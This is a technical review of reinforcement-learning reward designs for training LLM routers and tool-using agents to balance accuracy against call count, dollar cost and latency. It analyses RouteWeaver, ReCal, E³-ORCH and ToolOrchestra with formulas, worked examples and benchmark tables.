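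In 1,122 of the 13,517 training examples, no tool is suitable. The agent gets a reward of 1 on these if it makes no calls and 0 otherwise, which teaches it not to call tools when none is suitable.

Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twice, once without the penalty and once with a budget equal to the reference count, which leaves no slack. The scores come from three tool-use benchmarks.

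| Training | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Budget with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Budget without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On two of the benchmarks, the tight budget did worse than no penalty. An agent sometimes has to look something up or correct a failed call, and the reference solution may not include those steps. But the evidence for this is thin, because when Abdelaziz and colleagues kept the same reward but used a different model to write the training conversations, the score on BFCL Multi-Turn fell from 29.0 to 22.6, almost as much as it fell when they removed the slack.

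*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) estimates a question's difficulty from the share of rollouts that succeed, without a reference solution. It penalizes calls only in rollouts with right answers, and only if more than a fifth of the group is right. It also limits how far the penalty can change a rollout's advantage, so that the penalty can't outweigh correctness. The paper's seven-billion-parameter model solves math problems with a code interpreter. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, it made 0.02 calls per question, compared with 0.83 under ordinary GRPO training. Accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%, so a call count near zero didn't mean that the model had stopped making calls it needed. On AIME 2024, the same model still made 1.45 calls per question, down from 2.02, and its accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%.

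Other agents have become more accurate with fewer calls. *Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) reports that training efficiency through a separate signal cut an agent's tool calls by orders of magnitude while its accuracy rose. *ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used OTC's score to train a model that decides whether a paper's figures and tables support or refute a claim. Adding the score cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by four to five points on two benchmarks.

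With only two possible answers, some rollouts will guess right without a call and set n to zero. Under OTC's score at Zhou and colleagues' settings, a right answer with one call still earns 0.90 of the full reward, while SlimSearcher's formula would give it almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues' reward also discourages skipping necessary calls, because the score multiplies the points for correct formatting too. If every right answer to a question used a tool, a wrong answer with no calls loses its formatting points, while a wrong answer that used the tool keeps some of them.

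### From counting calls to counting money

When models differ in price, a penalty per call can raise the total cost. Suppose a small worker costs 0.035 cents per call and a large one costs 3.5 cents, like the OpenAI models compared earlier. The small worker can answer 60% of questions, and the router can tell when it has failed. Trying the small worker first and calling the large one only if it fails takes an average of 1.4 calls and costs about 1.4 cents. Going straight to the large worker takes one call and costs 3.5 cents. A reward that counts calls would favor going straight to the large worker.

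Counting calls also doesn't measure how much each one does. S1-VL can write any Python code, so a single call could make several crops. Two searches run in parallel count the same as two run one after the other, although the user waits longer for the second pair. SlimSearcher's formula allows a different weight for each tool, but Xie and colleagues set every weight to 1, and they list not accounting for differences in price and latency among its limitations.

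Router training can use the correctness gate unchanged, as xRouter does. In principle, it can also compare each rollout with the cheapest successful one, using dollars instead of calls. If the cost includes the router's own tokens, the minimum is never zero, which removes SlimSearcher's problem with lucky guesses that use no tools.

The formulas themselves don't carry over, because prices vary much more than call counts. An agent rarely makes 100 times as many calls as necessary, but the large worker in the example costs 100 times as much as the small one. If the small worker succeeds once in a group, SlimSearcher's score for a right answer from the large worker is practically zero, and OTC's is 0.03. Training would then treat those right answers much like wrong ones. If the small worker succeeds only 10% of the time on a hard question, and four of the eight rollouts in a group use it, at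 least one of them will succeed in about a third of groups. OTC keeps the lowest count throughout training, which would make this worse because a single lucky success would set the standard for every later attempt. A router needs an efficiency score with a floor well above zero, like the bounded factor in CARE-PO.

Budgets have the same problem with scale. If the budget is one and a half times the price of the small worker, a single call to the large one costs about 66 times the budget. Abdelaziz and colleagues' formula would then subtract 4.9 from a reward whose other terms add up to at most 1.3, so a router's penalty would need a cap. To set the budget, a designer could run every worker on the training questions and record the cheapest that succeeds, but would have to repeat this for each new worker. A router that stays within the budget also gets no extra reward for spending less.

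Fang and Sun's method needs only the current group's success rate, so it is easier to apply to a changing pool. But for a router, that rate depends on which workers it has been calling. A question may look easy only because the large worker keeps solving it. The penalty would then push the router toward cheaper workers, and with a threshold of one fifth, the penalty would stop only after most of the answers were wrong.

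S1-VL's bonus for making a call is the least suitable fix for a router, because the router could earn it on every question by calling the cheapest worker and ignoring the reply.

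## RouteWeaver and ReCal: separate training signals for correctness and cost

Most of the rewards described so far combine correctness and cost into one number before training compares the rollouts. Training then reinforces whatever raised the total, regardless of which part raised it. Several systems from 2026 keep the two parts separate for longer.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate the problem using two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. For a router, one reward could be for a correct answer and the other for a cheap one. Suppose the worse rollout earns neither. GRPO adds the rewards and divides by the standard deviation, so the better rollout gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it was correct, cheap or both. Weighting correctness at 0.9 and low cost at 0.1 doesn't change this, because the weights cancel in the division. Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward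 within the group before weighting and adding them. With those weights, the better rollout gets 0.64 if it was only correct, 0.07 if only cheap, and 0.71 if both.

The order also affects how much the influence of cost varies between questions. If the reward is correctness minus λ times cost, the influence of cost relative to correctness is λ times the standard deviation of cost, divided by the standard deviation of correctness. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes the same effect for any two rewards, where the one that varies less within the group loses influence. Costs might have a standard deviation of 0.1 cents on a question where every rollout uses small workers, and 10 cents on one where some rollouts use a large worker. If the success rate is the same on both questions, cost has 100 times as much influence on the second. Normalizing correctness and cost separately gives cost the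 same influence on both.

But separate normalization makes the price of a mistake vary between questions. With a summed reward, saving one cent is worth the same fraction of a right answer on every question. If the two are normalized separately, with a weight of 0.1 on cost and half the rollouts right, the implied price of a mistake is 18 times the standard deviation of cost, or 1.8 cents on the first question and $1.80 on the second.

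*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that summing rewards before normalizing them discards information about how a rollout traded one reward against another, because rollouts with equal sums get equal advantages. But if the weights match what a user would pay for a correct answer, rollouts with equal sums are equally good, and there is nothing to gain from distinguishing them. Separate normalization is therefore easier to defend as a way to make training work than as a way to represent what the user would pay.

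### Three ways to organize the calls

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RouteWeaver*, apply the idea to a router that also chooses how to organize its calls. The router is a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, and its six workers range from Qwen3 8B to Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For each question, it first names one of three modes:

- In single-round mode, it makes exactly one call.
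- In multi-round mode, it makes two to four calls in succession, and each worker after the first also sees the previous reply.
- In agentic mode, it builds a workflow of up to eight calls. It gives each worker a role (planner, executor, verifier or summarizer) and chooses which earlier replies that worker sees. Independent calls can run in parallel.

The first two modes require at least one call, so the router can't save money by answering from memory alone in those modes, though it can still accept a weak worker's guess. The prompt identifies workers by number and describes their capabilities, but like Router-R1's prompt, it gives no prices.

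A right answer earns a task reward of 1 and an efficiency reward of

1 / (1 + C/C_ref)

where C is the cost of the worker calls at fixed prices, excluding the router's own tokens. A wrong answer earns 0 for both, and a rollout that breaks the rules of its mode ends at once with −1 for both. Wang and colleagues set C_ref to 0.71 cents, the 95th percentile of cost in a sample of 1,024 rollouts from early in training, and then kept it fixed. An answer that costs C_ref has an efficiency score of 0.5, so most right answers score between 0.5 and 1.

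If the two rewards were simply added with weights 1 − α and α, a right answer would never earn less than 1 − α, however expensive it was. A more expensive mode would therefore be worth using at any price if it raised the chance of success by a factor of more than 1/(1 − α), which is 1.11 at α = 0.1 and 2 at α = 0.5. RouteWeaver instead normalizes the two rewards separately and mixes the resulting advantages:

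A = (1 − α) × A_task + α × A_efficiency

### A worked group

The table compares the two methods at α = 0.1 for two hypothetical groups of four rollouts. A cheap rollout costs a tenth of C_ref, and an expensive one costs C_ref. Correct rollouts score 0.91 for efficiency if they are cheap and 0.50 if they are expensive. The advantages use the sample standard deviation, as in RouteWeaver.

| Group | Rollout | Sum, then normalize | Normalize separately, then mix |
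|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, two wrong | Right and cheap | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Two right, two wrong | Right and expensive | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Two right, two wrong | Wrong (both) | −0.87 | −0.86 |
| All right | Cheap (two) | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| All right | Expensive (two) | −0.87 | −0.09 |

In the mixed group, the choice of method makes little difference because the efficiency score already depends on correctness, so both rewards favor the same rollouts. In the all-right group, normalizing the sum gives cost the same weight as a right-or-wrong comparison for any α above zero, while normalizing the rewards separately multiplies that weight by α. A group of four wrong answers provides no signal under either method.

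Separate normalization still treats large and small savings alike. If the cheap rollouts in the group where every answer was correct had cost only 1% less than the expensive ones, the advantages would still be ±0.09. RouteWeaver ignores a reward whose standard deviation within a group is below 0.0001, but for cheap calls this threshold excludes only cost differences below about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

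RouteWeaver also computes separate advantages for the choice of mode and the rest of the router's output. The words that name the mode get an advantage based on how that mode's average reward compares with the group's average. The rest gets an advantage based on how the rollout compares with others in the same mode. Suppose a group has four single-round rollouts, one of them correct, and four workflow rollouts, three of them correct. Ordinary GRPO would give the correct single-round rollout an advantage of 0.94 for its whole output, which makes the router more likely to choose single-round mode again. RouteWeaver gives −0.47 to the choice of mode and 1.40 to the rest. Training then discourages single-round mode on this question, but reinforces that rollout's choice of worker in case the router picks the mode anyway.

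### Accuracy at four cost weights

Wang and colleagues tested RouteWeaver on 1,060 questions in mathematics, coding, knowledge, logical reasoning and factual recall, and averaged accuracy across the five domains. Without a cost term, RouteWeaver scored 61.4%, compared with 55.3% for Router-R1, the best of ten other routers.

| α | Average accuracy | Worker cost relative to α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.4% | 100% |
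| 0.1 | 60.4% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 58.3% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 50.2% | 14% |

The loss of 1.0 point at α = 0.1 is smaller than the standard error of an average over this many questions, about 1.6 points, so the first 23% cut in cost may not have lowered accuracy. The last step, from α = 0.3 to 0.5, saved another 25% of the original cost but lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, to well below Router-R1's. The results show no sudden jump like the one in Router-R1's, but each weight was run only once, so chance could have hidden a jump as easily as it could have created one.

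It's unclear how the router saved money at α = 0.5, because the paper reports mode shares only for α = 0. At the paper's prices, moving every call from Qwen3 30B to an 8B worker would save 80% to 83% even if the number of tokens stayed the same. The 86% saving at α = 0.5 could therefore come mostly from accepting weaker workers' replies, from making fewer calls, or from both.

Without a cost term, the router used workflows for 99% of the logical reasoning questions and single calls for 96% of the recall questions. A cost term can therefore save the most on the reasoning questions. Cheap answers are also most often right by luck on those questions, because they ask only whether a set of conditions can all be satisfied, and a random answer is right about half the time.

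### A collapse without a cost term

RouteWeaver's training lasts 90 steps and gradually lets the router choose the mode. For the first 25 steps, the training program assigns a mode to every question and rewards only correctness, even in runs that later penalize cost. Over the next 50 steps, the share of questions with an assigned mode falls steadily to zero, and a small penalty applies if the average probability of any mode drops below 5%. The router chooses freely for the last 15 steps.

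When Wang and colleagues removed this schedule, the router sent every test question to a single call, and accuracy fell to 55.6%. A cost penalty can't have caused this, because the run used α = 0. They say the schedule is meant to prevent early preferences from leaving the other modes undertrained.

The advantages suggest how such a preference becomes permanent. If all eight rollouts on a question choose the same mode, its average equals the group's and the advantage for choosing it is zero, so training does nothing to restore the other modes. Single calls were probably favored early on, because they have the fewest rules to break and a broken rule earns −1. Removing the schedule also removed the 5% penalty, so the test doesn't show which mattered more.

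If a router settles on one cheap call, its designer should therefore train it once without a cost term to check whether the cost weight is the cause. If the router still settles on one call, lowering the weight won't help, but more exploration might.

The paper's other ablation replaced the separate advantages for mode and execution with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy fell to 58.8%, and the router used multi-round mode on 82% of questions. This run also used α = 0, with correctness as the only reward, so it doesn't test whether separating correctness from cost helps.

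### ReCal's five rewards

Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ReCal*, do test separate normalization. They use the same six workers as Router-R1, a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 router, and the same mix of 14,000 training questions. The reward has five components:

- The answer reward is the F1 score between the router's answer and the reference answer.
- The information reward is the F1 score between the workers' replies and the reference answer.
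- The format reward is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise.
- The routing reward depends on the number of calls.
- The balance reward is higher for workers that the router has used less in recent steps.

The last four count only if the answer's F1 exceeds a threshold, whose value the paper doesn't give. A low threshold would let some wrong answers pass. For example, "12 October 2017" has an F1 of 0.33 against "12 August 2018" because they share one word in three.

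ReCal normalizes each component within a group of four rollouts, then takes a weighted sum using weights that are also unpublished. It gives somewhat more weight to questions whose rollouts differ a lot in reward, then normalizes the result within each dataset so that neither dataset dominates.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, ReCal's answers matched the reference exactly 48.1% of the time, compared with 41.4% for a rerun of Router-R1. That is a gain of 6.7 percentage points, or 16% in relative terms, though the paper calls it a relative gain of 6.7%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one change, since Router-R1 also differs in using PPO and training on exact match.

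The ablations isolate the effect better. The average fell from 48.1% to 43.0% when the summed reward was normalized instead of each component, to 45.6% when the components stayed separate but the adjustments for questions and datasets were removed, and to 36.4% when both the reward design and those adjustments were removed. With 3,125 test questions, a gap of five points is too large to be sampling error, but there are no repeated training runs to show how much ReCal's results vary by chance.

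None of this shows that ReCal saves money. Its routing reward is based on the number of calls, not their prices, and Yu and colleagues don't report spending. In their case study, ReCal sends a question about who introduced the geological principle of uniformitarianism to Llama 3.1 70B and then to Mixtral 8x22B, and returns the correct answer, James Hutton. Router-R1 calls only the 70B model and returns the wrong answer, Charles Lyell. A penalty on calls is meant to discourage second calls like ReCal's, but this one may have prevented a mistake.

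### Does even use help the user?

A user has no reason to care whether a router uses all its workers equally. If one worker offers the best value on most questions, using them all equally means paying more or getting worse answers. ReCal's balance reward also ignores price. If the router has been sending most questions to a cheap model, the balance reward favors an expensive one on questions that both can answer. The balance reward would help save money only if the router had been overusing an expensive worker, as Router-R1 did when it trained without a cost term.

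The correctness threshold limits the harm, since a rarely used worker earns the bonus only if the answer is good enough. But separate normalization makes the bonus count most on easy questions. If all four rollouts are right, well formatted and use one call each, the bonus is almost the only difference between them, so training favors the worker that the router has used least.

The evidence for the balance reward is that training became unstable and the reward fell substantially without it. Yu and colleagues conclude that it prevents collapse. When they removed the routing reward as well, the number of calls dropped sharply late in training. Nothing in the reward discouraged calls anymore, so a cost penalty can't explain this collapse either. Presumably the router could earn the balance reward only by calling a worker, so removing it took away a reason to call.

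They report no accuracy for these variants and didn't try turning the balance reward off once the router had learned to use its workers. The case for the balance reward is therefore that it aids exploration, and RouteWeaver's schedule is a better model for that. RouteWeaver's penalty applies only when a mode has nearly disappeared, so it doesn't push toward equal use, and it fades out before training ends. If the balance reward faded out in the same way, the final training steps would reward only correctness and cost.

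### Comparing decisions from the same point

RouteWeaver and ReCal compare whole rollouts, so a good early decision can look expensive because of what the router did later. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead compares alternative decisions made from the same point. Its router proposes a milestone, plans the subtasks, assigns them to workers, reads the results, and repeats until it can answer. The training program returns to a milestone or plan in a finished rollout, keeps everything before it, samples alternatives, and runs each one to the end. Two initial rollouts can produce up to 16 more.

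Each decision gets three rewards. The cost reward compares the price-weighted tokens spent after the decision with the average for its alternatives. The completeness reward is 1 if the decision is well formed and can be carried out. The performance reward rises with the number of continuations that succeed, quickly at first and then leveling off. By the published formula, a decision with four continuations gets 0.50 if none succeeds, 0.78 if one does, 0.92 if two do, and just over 0.99 if all four do. The program normalizes the three rewards separately and adds them with weights of 1 for performance and 0.1 for each of the others.

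The cost reward doesn't depend on correctness, so a cheap route to a wrong answer still earns credit. But if every continuation fails, the weight of 0.1 limits how strongly training favors the cheapest one, whereas with a summed reward that preference could have full strength.

The table shows average performance and thousands of price-weighted worker tokens per task. The middle column covers simulated household tasks and online shopping.

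| Training | Mathematics | Household and shopping | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3 / 6.2 | 66.5 / 3.3 | 14.2 / 10.4 |
| Summed reward | 50.5 / 7.2 | 64.5 / 3.5 | 12.9 / 10.9 |
| No cost reward | 50.6 / 11.3 | 65.1 / 5.7 | 13.5 / 12.9 |
| Ordinary rollouts | 48.8 / 7.8 | 62.3 / 4.4 | 10.0 / 11.8 |

This is the most direct test of separate normalization for a router penalized for the cost of its calls. Summing the rewards before normalizing them lowered performance by 1.3 to 2.0 points and used 5% to 16% more tokens. Removing the cost reward raised token use by 24% to 82% without improving performance, so the cost reward mostly cut unnecessary token use. Replacing the branching with ordinary rollouts hurt performance more than either change. In a separate test, removing the completeness reward reduced the share of executable plans from 95.4% to 60.4%.

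However, the choice of worker was artificial, because both workers in training were the same Qwen2.5 7B model, one with twice the context window and tokens labeled as twice as expensive. The router did learn to vary its choice. During training, the cheaper worker's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on MATH-500 and fell from 55% to 32% on household tasks. But this is weak evidence about choosing between models that really differ in ability and price.

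### When separate signals are not enough

Even when the signals are separate, lowering a reward's weight may not reduce its effect on training. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on math problems, with one reward for a right answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Staying under the limit was much easier to learn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME problems by less than one percentage point, with or without separate normalization. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share. Keeping costs low is similarly easier for a router than getting the right answer.

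Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better. With separate normalization, this condition raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but overlong responses also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the same condition and a summed reward, accuracy was 53.3% and 29.2% of responses were too long, so the condition and the separate normalization each improved accuracy.

A simpler way to keep weights from canceling is to skip the division by the standard deviation, as FLyBy does. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task with rewards for correct calls and correct format. In training, the model earned about as much reward for correct calls as with GDPO, but none of its test outputs were correctly formatted.

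Separate normalization has also failed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes four unsuccessful variants of GDPO, none of which beat a single gated reward. It offers dilution as one explanation, since correctness makes up only a fifth of the total weight when five components are each normalized and weighted equally. It recommends gating the other rewards on correctness. However, one of the four variants did gate its extra rewards, and it had learned nothing when it ran out of memory after about 213 steps, so the logs don't show that gating would have fixed the problem.

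A summed reward can also work well, as it did for Cui and colleagues, whose gated reward gave low cost a weight of 0.1. Summing exaggerates the cost term most in groups where every rollout is correct. Cui and colleagues should have had few such groups, because they ran reinforcement learning only on questions that stronger models had failed.

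## ToolOrchestra: one router trained on accuracy, cost and latency

ToolOrchestra, a method from NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, trains a router on accuracy, cost and latency together, with weights that change from task to task. Unlike the routers described so far, this one loses reward for being slow. Su and colleagues released a first paper on the method in November 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

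ToolOrchestra's router is a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters. It has up to 50 turns, and in each one it can search the web or a local index, run Python code, use a function such as a flight-status lookup, or call another model. The models it can call include coding models, specialized mathematics models and general-purpose models such as GPT-5.

To describe each worker model, Su and colleagues had it attempt ten training tasks, and another model wrote the description from the transcripts and results. That model described Qwen3-32B as strong in biology but making mistakes in chemical names. Router-R1's descriptions came from public documentation.

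### Tasks that are hard to guess

The training tasks are reasoning questions from a public dataset and synthetic tasks in ten domains, such as medicine and railways. In one synthetic task, a restaurant customer wants to repeat last Monday's dinner booking next Wednesday if the same dishes and a large enough table are available, pay the same way and collect loyalty points. The reference solution has a dozen steps. The router succeeds only if it leaves the database in the right state, works on the right entries and mentions any required information. Su and colleagues list 4,063 of these synthetic tasks, but according to NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems*, training used only 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts.

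A router is very unlikely to complete such an errand by luck. Su and colleagues also removed errands that need no action, so a router that stopped calling tools would fail all the remaining ones. The reasoning questions lack this protection because the router can try to answer them from memory.

For each task, the training program gives the router a random subset of the tools. It also varies the prices, using ten providers' price lists. As with xRouter, this is meant to keep the router from memorizing one pool. Each training batch has 16 tasks with eight rollouts per task.

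### The reward

For a rollout τ with n tools available, the program records a list of n + 3 numbers:

M(τ) = [calls to tool 1, …, calls to tool n, outcome, −dollars, −seconds]

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with GPT-5 judging the answers to questions. The program then rescales each entry k by its minimum and maximum among the rollouts on the same task:

m_k(τ) = (M_k(τ) − min_k) / (max_k − min_k)

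If all the rollouts have the same value for an entry, that entry becomes 0. The reward is a weighted sum for a success and nothing for a failure:

R(τ) = Σ p_k × m_k(τ) if the rollout succeeds, and 0 if it fails

The weights p_k, each between 0 and 1, make up the preference vector. For every preference vector, the router's prompt includes a written instruction that states the same preferences.

Dollar cost and time enter the reward as negative numbers, so cheaper and faster rollouts score higher. In a group with both successes and failures, each success's reward is the full outcome weight plus its scores for cost, time and tool use. If every rollout in the group succeeds, the outcome entry is the same for all of them and drops out, so only the other scores count.

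### A tenth of a cent or a dollar

Suppose all eight rollouts on a task succeed and differ only in cost, with two rollouts at each of four costs. The table shows two such groups, both with a weight of 0.5 on cost. The gap between the cheapest and most expensive rollouts is a tenth of a cent in one group and a dollar in the other.

| Cost, small gap | Cost, large gap | Cost score | Reward | Advantage |
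|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 cents | 5 cents | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 5.02 cents | 25 cents | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5.05 cents | 55 cents | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| 5.10 cents | 105 cents | 0.0 | 0.00 | −1.53 |

The two groups have identical effects on training. When every rollout succeeds, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cause this even without the rescaling, but the rescaling also causes it in groups that contain failures.

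For example, suppose outcome and cost each have a weight of 1 and the other weights are 0. Three rollouts succeed at 5.0 cents, three succeed at 5.1 cents, and two fail at costs in between. Their rewards are 2, 1 and 0 respectively, so a tenth of a cent counts as much as the difference between success and failure. The mean reward is 1.125, so the successes at 5.1 cents have an advantage of −0.16 and training makes them less probable.

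Failed rollouts also affect the scale. If one of the two failures had taken many turns and cost a dollar, the successes would score 1 and 0.999 for cost, and training would reinforce both about equally. Whether training encourages the 5.1-cent route therefore depends on how much an unrelated failure cost.

Small gaps in cost and time are often due to chance. Chen and colleagues found that thinking tokens vary between repeats of a query, and waiting times depend on how busy a provider is. Eight rollouts that take the same route will therefore differ in cost and time, and the rescaling stretches those differences to the full range. This should average out over many tasks, but it makes each update noisier.

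A fixed budget avoids the problem. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) give full credit for any cost up to a target, then reduce it steadily to zero at twice the target. Saving another tenth of a cent below the target earns nothing extra. But they add this credit to the score for correctness instead of giving it only when the answer is correct. They also add credit for correct format and for varied, parallel tool use. Each of the four parts is worth up to 1, so a wrong answer with full marks on the other three parts earns 3, while a right answer in the correct format that is far over budget and uses little variety earns 2.

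*MemPilot* (2026) trains a router to prepare stored memories for an agent, and follows ToolOrchestra in weighting quality, cost and latency. It normalizes the three separately, as RouteWeaver does with its two rewards, so a tiny gap in cost still has as much influence as a large one.

### What the filter drops

Su and colleagues drop groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.1, because they expect the rollouts in such a group to behave alike and provide little to learn from. This filter always drops a group of eight failures, because every reward in it is 0.

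The filter can't reliably remove groups whose rollouts differ only by a trivial cost, because the rescaling comes first. If all eight rollouts succeed and differ only in cost, which has weight p, their rewards always run from 0 to p and their standard deviation lies between 0.25p and 0.5p. The filter therefore keeps every such group when p is at least 0.4 and drops every one when p is below 0.2, whether the rollouts differ by a tenth of a cent or by a dollar.

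Differences in cost and time can also cancel out. If cost and time have equal weights, and some successful rollouts are cheap and slow while the rest are expensive and fast, all of them earn the same reward and the filter drops the group.

In a longer version of the paper, Su and colleagues retrained the router without the filter, and the reward rose more slowly and leveled off earlier. They also tested the two other filters, which remove rollouts with malformed tool calls and rollouts without a valid answer. Without the filter for invalid answers, the reward began to fall after about 400 steps.

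These tests measure only the training reward, which is a poor measure of spending. The program rescales costs separately for each task, so halving the cost of every rollout would leave the cost scores unchanged.

### Asking an untrained model to save money

Su and colleagues first tested whether prompting could make a model route well without training. They gave GPT-5 and the untrained Qwen3-8B 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and four models to call: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They instructed both models to get the best results at the lowest cost.

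When prompted to act as a router, Qwen3-8B sent 73% of its calls to GPT-5, the most expensive choice. GPT-5 in the same role sent 98% of its calls to itself or GPT-5-mini, with about two-thirds going to GPT-5-mini. Su and colleagues conclude that a prompted router either defaults to the strongest model or favors models from its own family.

The result for Qwen3-8B supports this better than the result for GPT-5 does. GPT-5-mini is much cheaper than GPT-5, so a router that calls it two-thirds of the time may well be following the instruction to save money. The shares also don't show which calls were mistakes. On questions this hard, a small model might be right to call GPT-5 most of the time.

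### Accuracy, cost and time

The main results cover Humanity's Last Exam, FRAMES and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies. In the table, "basic tools" means search, code execution and domain functions. Cost and time are per question, averaged over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

| Router | Tools | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cents | Minutes |
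|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 23.4% | 66.3% | – | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | Basic and models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Basic and models | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Basic and models | 32.8% | 74.2% | 75.6% | 29.7 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic and models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 | 18.3 |
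| ToolOrchestra's router | Basic and models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 | 8.2 |

On average, the trained router cost 70% less and took 59% less time than GPT-5 with basic tools. These averages exclude τ²-Bench, where the router cost 10.3 cents and took 8.6 minutes per task, while GPT-5 cost 31.3 cents and took 20.2 minutes.

Its lead in accuracy is much less certain. The 2.3-point lead on FRAMES is 19 of 824 questions, or about one standard error if the two sets of answers are independent. The two-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam could also be due to chance, even if the test used all of the roughly 2,100 questions without images. The abstract's claim that the router beats GPT-5 "by a wide margin" on FRAMES and τ²-Bench is true only of the comparison with GPT-5 using the full set of tools and models.

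GPT-5 did worse with that full set than with basic tools, and on Humanity's Last Exam it did worse than with no tools at all. Su and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5's tendency to delegate to GPT-5-mini. If they are right, GPT-5 lost accuracy by using the weaker model's answers to questions it could have answered better itself.

The abstract also describes the router as 2.5 times as efficient as GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the project page, Su and colleagues explain this as 30% of the cost and 2.5 times the speed. Both figures are close to the ratios of the averages in the table. Those averages also include FRAMES, so the saving on Humanity's Last Exam alone could be larger or smaller.

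The untrained Qwen3-8B is a better baseline than GPT-5 for judging the training, because it is the same model with the same tools. Replacing GPT-5 with an eight-billion-parameter router saves money on the router's own tokens, whatever reward it was trained on. Much of the accuracy also came from the models the router called. On Humanity's Last Exam, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 4.7% with basic tools and 30.6% once it could call other models. Training added 6.5 points and cut cost by 67% and time by 55%. The untrained router must have been making many expensive calls that did not help.

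Su and colleagues also varied the turn limit from 10 to 100. As the limit rose, every system spent more and scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam. The trained router scored higher than GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-235B at the same spending. Comparing systems across these limits gives stronger evidence than a single pair of averages, because any system can save money by stopping early.

The longer version of the paper also reports results for smaller routers. The 1.7-billion-parameter router scored 32.3% on Humanity's Last Exam at 12.6 cents, and the four-billion-parameter one scored 35.6% at 11.4 cents. Both cost more than the eight-billion-parameter router, even though smaller models are usually cheaper to run, probably because they made more wasted calls or needed more help. Even so, the smallest trained router beat the untrained Qwen3-8B on all three benchmarks at less than half the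 cost.

### Fewer calls to GPT-5

The table shows the average number of calls per task over the three benchmarks.

| Router | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-32B | Other models | Local search | Web search | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
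| ToolOrchestra's router | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Training reduced the router's total calls from 12.0 to 8.2 and its calls to GPT-5 from 6.0 to 1.6. The router called the cheaper GPT-5-mini more than three times as often as before, and it moved from web search to local search, which is also cheaper. The drop in GPT-5 calls probably accounts for most of the cost saving.

*SkillOrchestra* (2026) argues that routers trained by reinforcement learning often collapse into repeatedly calling one strong, expensive model, and names ToolOrchestra among such routers. The averages in the table show no such collapse, though they could hide a fixed pattern of calls on each benchmark. The mix of calls does seem to depend on the task, since the router used GPT-5 for about 40% of its steps on τ²-Bench, twice GPT-5's share of all calls in the table.

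### New models and new prices

To test the router on unfamiliar models, Su and colleagues replaced those in the pool with others, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and o3-mini. One replacement, Gemma 3 27B, was not entirely new, because the list of training tools includes it in a different role.

| Router with the new pool | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cents | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
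| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 12.6% | 34.9% | 38.3% | 37.9 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5 | 16.4% | 54.8% | 44.8% | 81.3 | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17.8% | 53.6% | 43.4% | 102.4 | 19.5 |
| ToolOrchestra's router | 22.0% | 73.8% | 48.8% | 34.8 | 8.2 |

The trained router was again the most accurate, cheapest and fastest. Its accuracy carried over well, especially on FRAMES, where it scored more than twice as high as the untrained Qwen3-8B.

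The trained router's savings carried over less well to the new pool. With the original pool, it cost 67% less than the untrained Qwen3-8B, but with the new one it cost only 8% less. Its cost per question nearly quadrupled, from 9.2 to 34.8 cents. The new pool contains expensive models, so some increase was likely, but the untrained router's cost rose by only 37%. Su and colleagues don't report which of the new models the trained router called. It may have called expensive models because their descriptions suggested they were worth the price, or it may have learned to limit its calls to GPT-5 without learning to avoid high prices in general.

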